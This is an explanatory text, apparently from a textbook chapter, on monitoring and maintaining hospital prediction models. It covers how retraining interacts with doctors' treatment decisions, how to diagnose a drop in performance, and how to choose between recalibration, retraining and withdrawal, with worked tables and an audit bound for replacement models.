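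Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles quickly if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. Strongly convex means roughly that the loss curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, with a single lowest point. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

Medical warnings can easily violate the last condition, because doctors act on a cut-off. Suppose a model predicts which patients on a ward will need intensive care, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. In one group of 100 patients, the risk is 50% without this treatment and 20% with it.

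| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat the group? | Patients who need intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | Yes | 20 of 100 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 50 of 100 |
| Retrained twice | 50% | Yes | 20 of 100 |

The original model's warnings prevented 30 cases. But 80 of the 100 flagged patients never needed intensive care, so the monitoring data show 80 apparent false alarms. Comparing predictions with outcomes will therefore make the model look as if it has become badly calibrated. If the hospital responds by retraining, the next version will not give the warning, and 30 more patients will deteriorate.

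The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the warnings. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes outcomes with the system in use from outcomes without it. Perdomo and colleagues' framework contains only outcomes under some deployed model, so it cannot represent the effect of deployment. A doctor deciding whom to treat wants to know each patient's risk without the system. A model that predicts this risk does not minimise performative risk, because successful treatment makes its predictions wrong.

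The hospital can estimate this by introducing the model ward by ward in random order and letting it run silently on the wards that are still waiting. Predictions on those wards cannot influence treatment, so treatment prompted by the model cannot explain a drop in performance there. This comparison is no longer possible once every ward uses the model. The hospital should then at least record who received treatment and when, because a fall in precision together with earlier treatment and fewer emergencies suggests that the model is helping. This is less of a problem for the pneumonia model, since seeing a patient sooner doesn't change whether the patient arrived with pneumonia. However, that model influences who gets an X-ray, which the hospital can address by following up unflagged patients.

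### Finding the cause of a drop

When the sequential test gives an alarm that treatment effects do not explain, the claim may require the hospital to stop using the score. Staff can then keep the model running silently while they look for the cause.

They should check the data first, because a fault there can produce the same drop as any other cause and may be quick to fix. They should find out whether more fields have gone missing, a join has failed, the system is using last week's laboratory values, or a software update has changed a unit or a code. They should also check how outcomes are recorded. If the hospital has changed its definition of pneumonia, the drop may have nothing to do with the inputs.

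If the data are sound, the next step is to compare the model's error within groups of similar patients. In the earlier example with two age groups, the model's overall error was 6%. Suppose it is now 11%. Two quite different situations could produce this number:

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 90% of patients, error 5% | 10% of patients, error 15% | 6% |
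| The population has changed | 40% of patients, error 5% | 60% of patients, error 15% | 11% |
| The relation has changed | 90% of patients, error 10% | 10% of patients, error 20% | 11% |

In the second row, the model predicts as well as before for each kind of patient, but the hospital sees more patients of the kind that is hard to predict. In the third, the model does worse for patients whose records look the same as before. The relation between inputs and outcome may have changed, for instance because of a new variant of the disease, or the patients may differ in something the records omit, such as whether they live in a nursing home. Small groups make this comparison imprecise, so the hospital may need several more weeks of outcomes to tell the second row from the third.

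### Choosing between repair, recalibration, retraining and withdrawal

A data fault calls for repair rather than retraining. Retraining on faulty data would teach the model to work with the fault, and the model's performance might drop again once somebody fixed the feed. When several faults occur together, their size is a poor guide to which matters most. In week 6 of the streaming example, a failed join affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little, while correcting a table of payment types would have gained the most. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in sensitivity outweighed the gain in precision.

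**Recalibration** changes the predicted percentages and leaves the ranking of patients alone. It is suitable if AUROC has held up but the percentages are too high or too low. Under label shift, one can calculate the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease in the population / old odds of disease in the population)

This adjustment changes the August model's estimate of 9% to the correct 84% for January. Recalibration needs far fewer new outcomes than retraining because it estimates one or two numbers instead of a whole model. It cannot help if the model now ranks patients badly.

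**Retraining** is appropriate if the relation has changed in a way the model can learn from new data, or if the hospital now sees many patients of a kind that was rare in the original data. It takes time because the hospital first has to collect enough outcomes under the new conditions. Vadlamani and colleagues think this rules out retraining the full model as an immediate response, since corrections after release have to be fast.

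**Withdrawal** is therefore often the right first step, and sometimes the only one needed. It requires a working alternative. If nurses have relied on the score for two years, going back to their own judgement may require training and extra staff, so the hospital should plan for this before it starts to use the model. Withdrawal can also be partial. If a change in the population has made the results unacceptable only for patients over eighty, the hospital can stop using the score for those patients alone.

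### Auditing the replacement

A retrained model may do better on new patients and worse on the old ones. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a medical imaging model that its developers update with data from a second hospital's new scanners. The update must not harm the first hospital's patients. Suppose a replacement changes the error rates as follows, with invented numbers:

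| | Old kind of patient (70% of the total) | New kind of patient (30%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 14% | 8.4% |
| Replacement | 10% | 8% | 9.4% |

Using the replacement for every patient would leave the hospital as a whole worse off, even though an audit on the new patients alone would show the error falling from 14% to 8%. The hospital would do better to keep the original model for the old kind of patient and use the replacement only for the new kind.

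Anjidani and colleagues derive a bound on the size of the change for the old population:

|R_old(new model) − R_old(old model)| ≤ G₁ + G₂ + D + S

G₁ and G₂ are the differences between each model's average loss on its own training sample and its risk on the population the sample came from. D is the difference between the two models' average losses on their own training samples. S is the difference between the new model's risks on the two populations. The bound follows from moving from one side to the other in these four steps and adding up their sizes. Large values of G₁ or G₂ suggest overfitting, and a large S suggests the populations are far apart.

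They also construct a score from the difference between the two models' outputs and the distance between the old and new inputs. On image benchmarks, this score reliably ranked potentially harmful updates. The method assumes covariate shift, so it does not apply when the relation between input and outcome has changed. The bound also limits only the size of the change and does not show its direction. If a hospital still has labelled records of old patients that neither model used in training, it can avoid these limitations by running both models on those records.

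The auditor has to repeat the external validation and the stress tests, as after any retraining. The monitor also needs a new upper bound U for the new model.

The claim should keep 0.88 as its reference value when a new version replaces the model. If each version is instead allowed to score up to 0.05 below the one before it, the AUROC can fall from 0.88 to 0.83 and then to 0.78, with each version staying within the limit. The floor of 0.80 would prevent the second drop but not the first.
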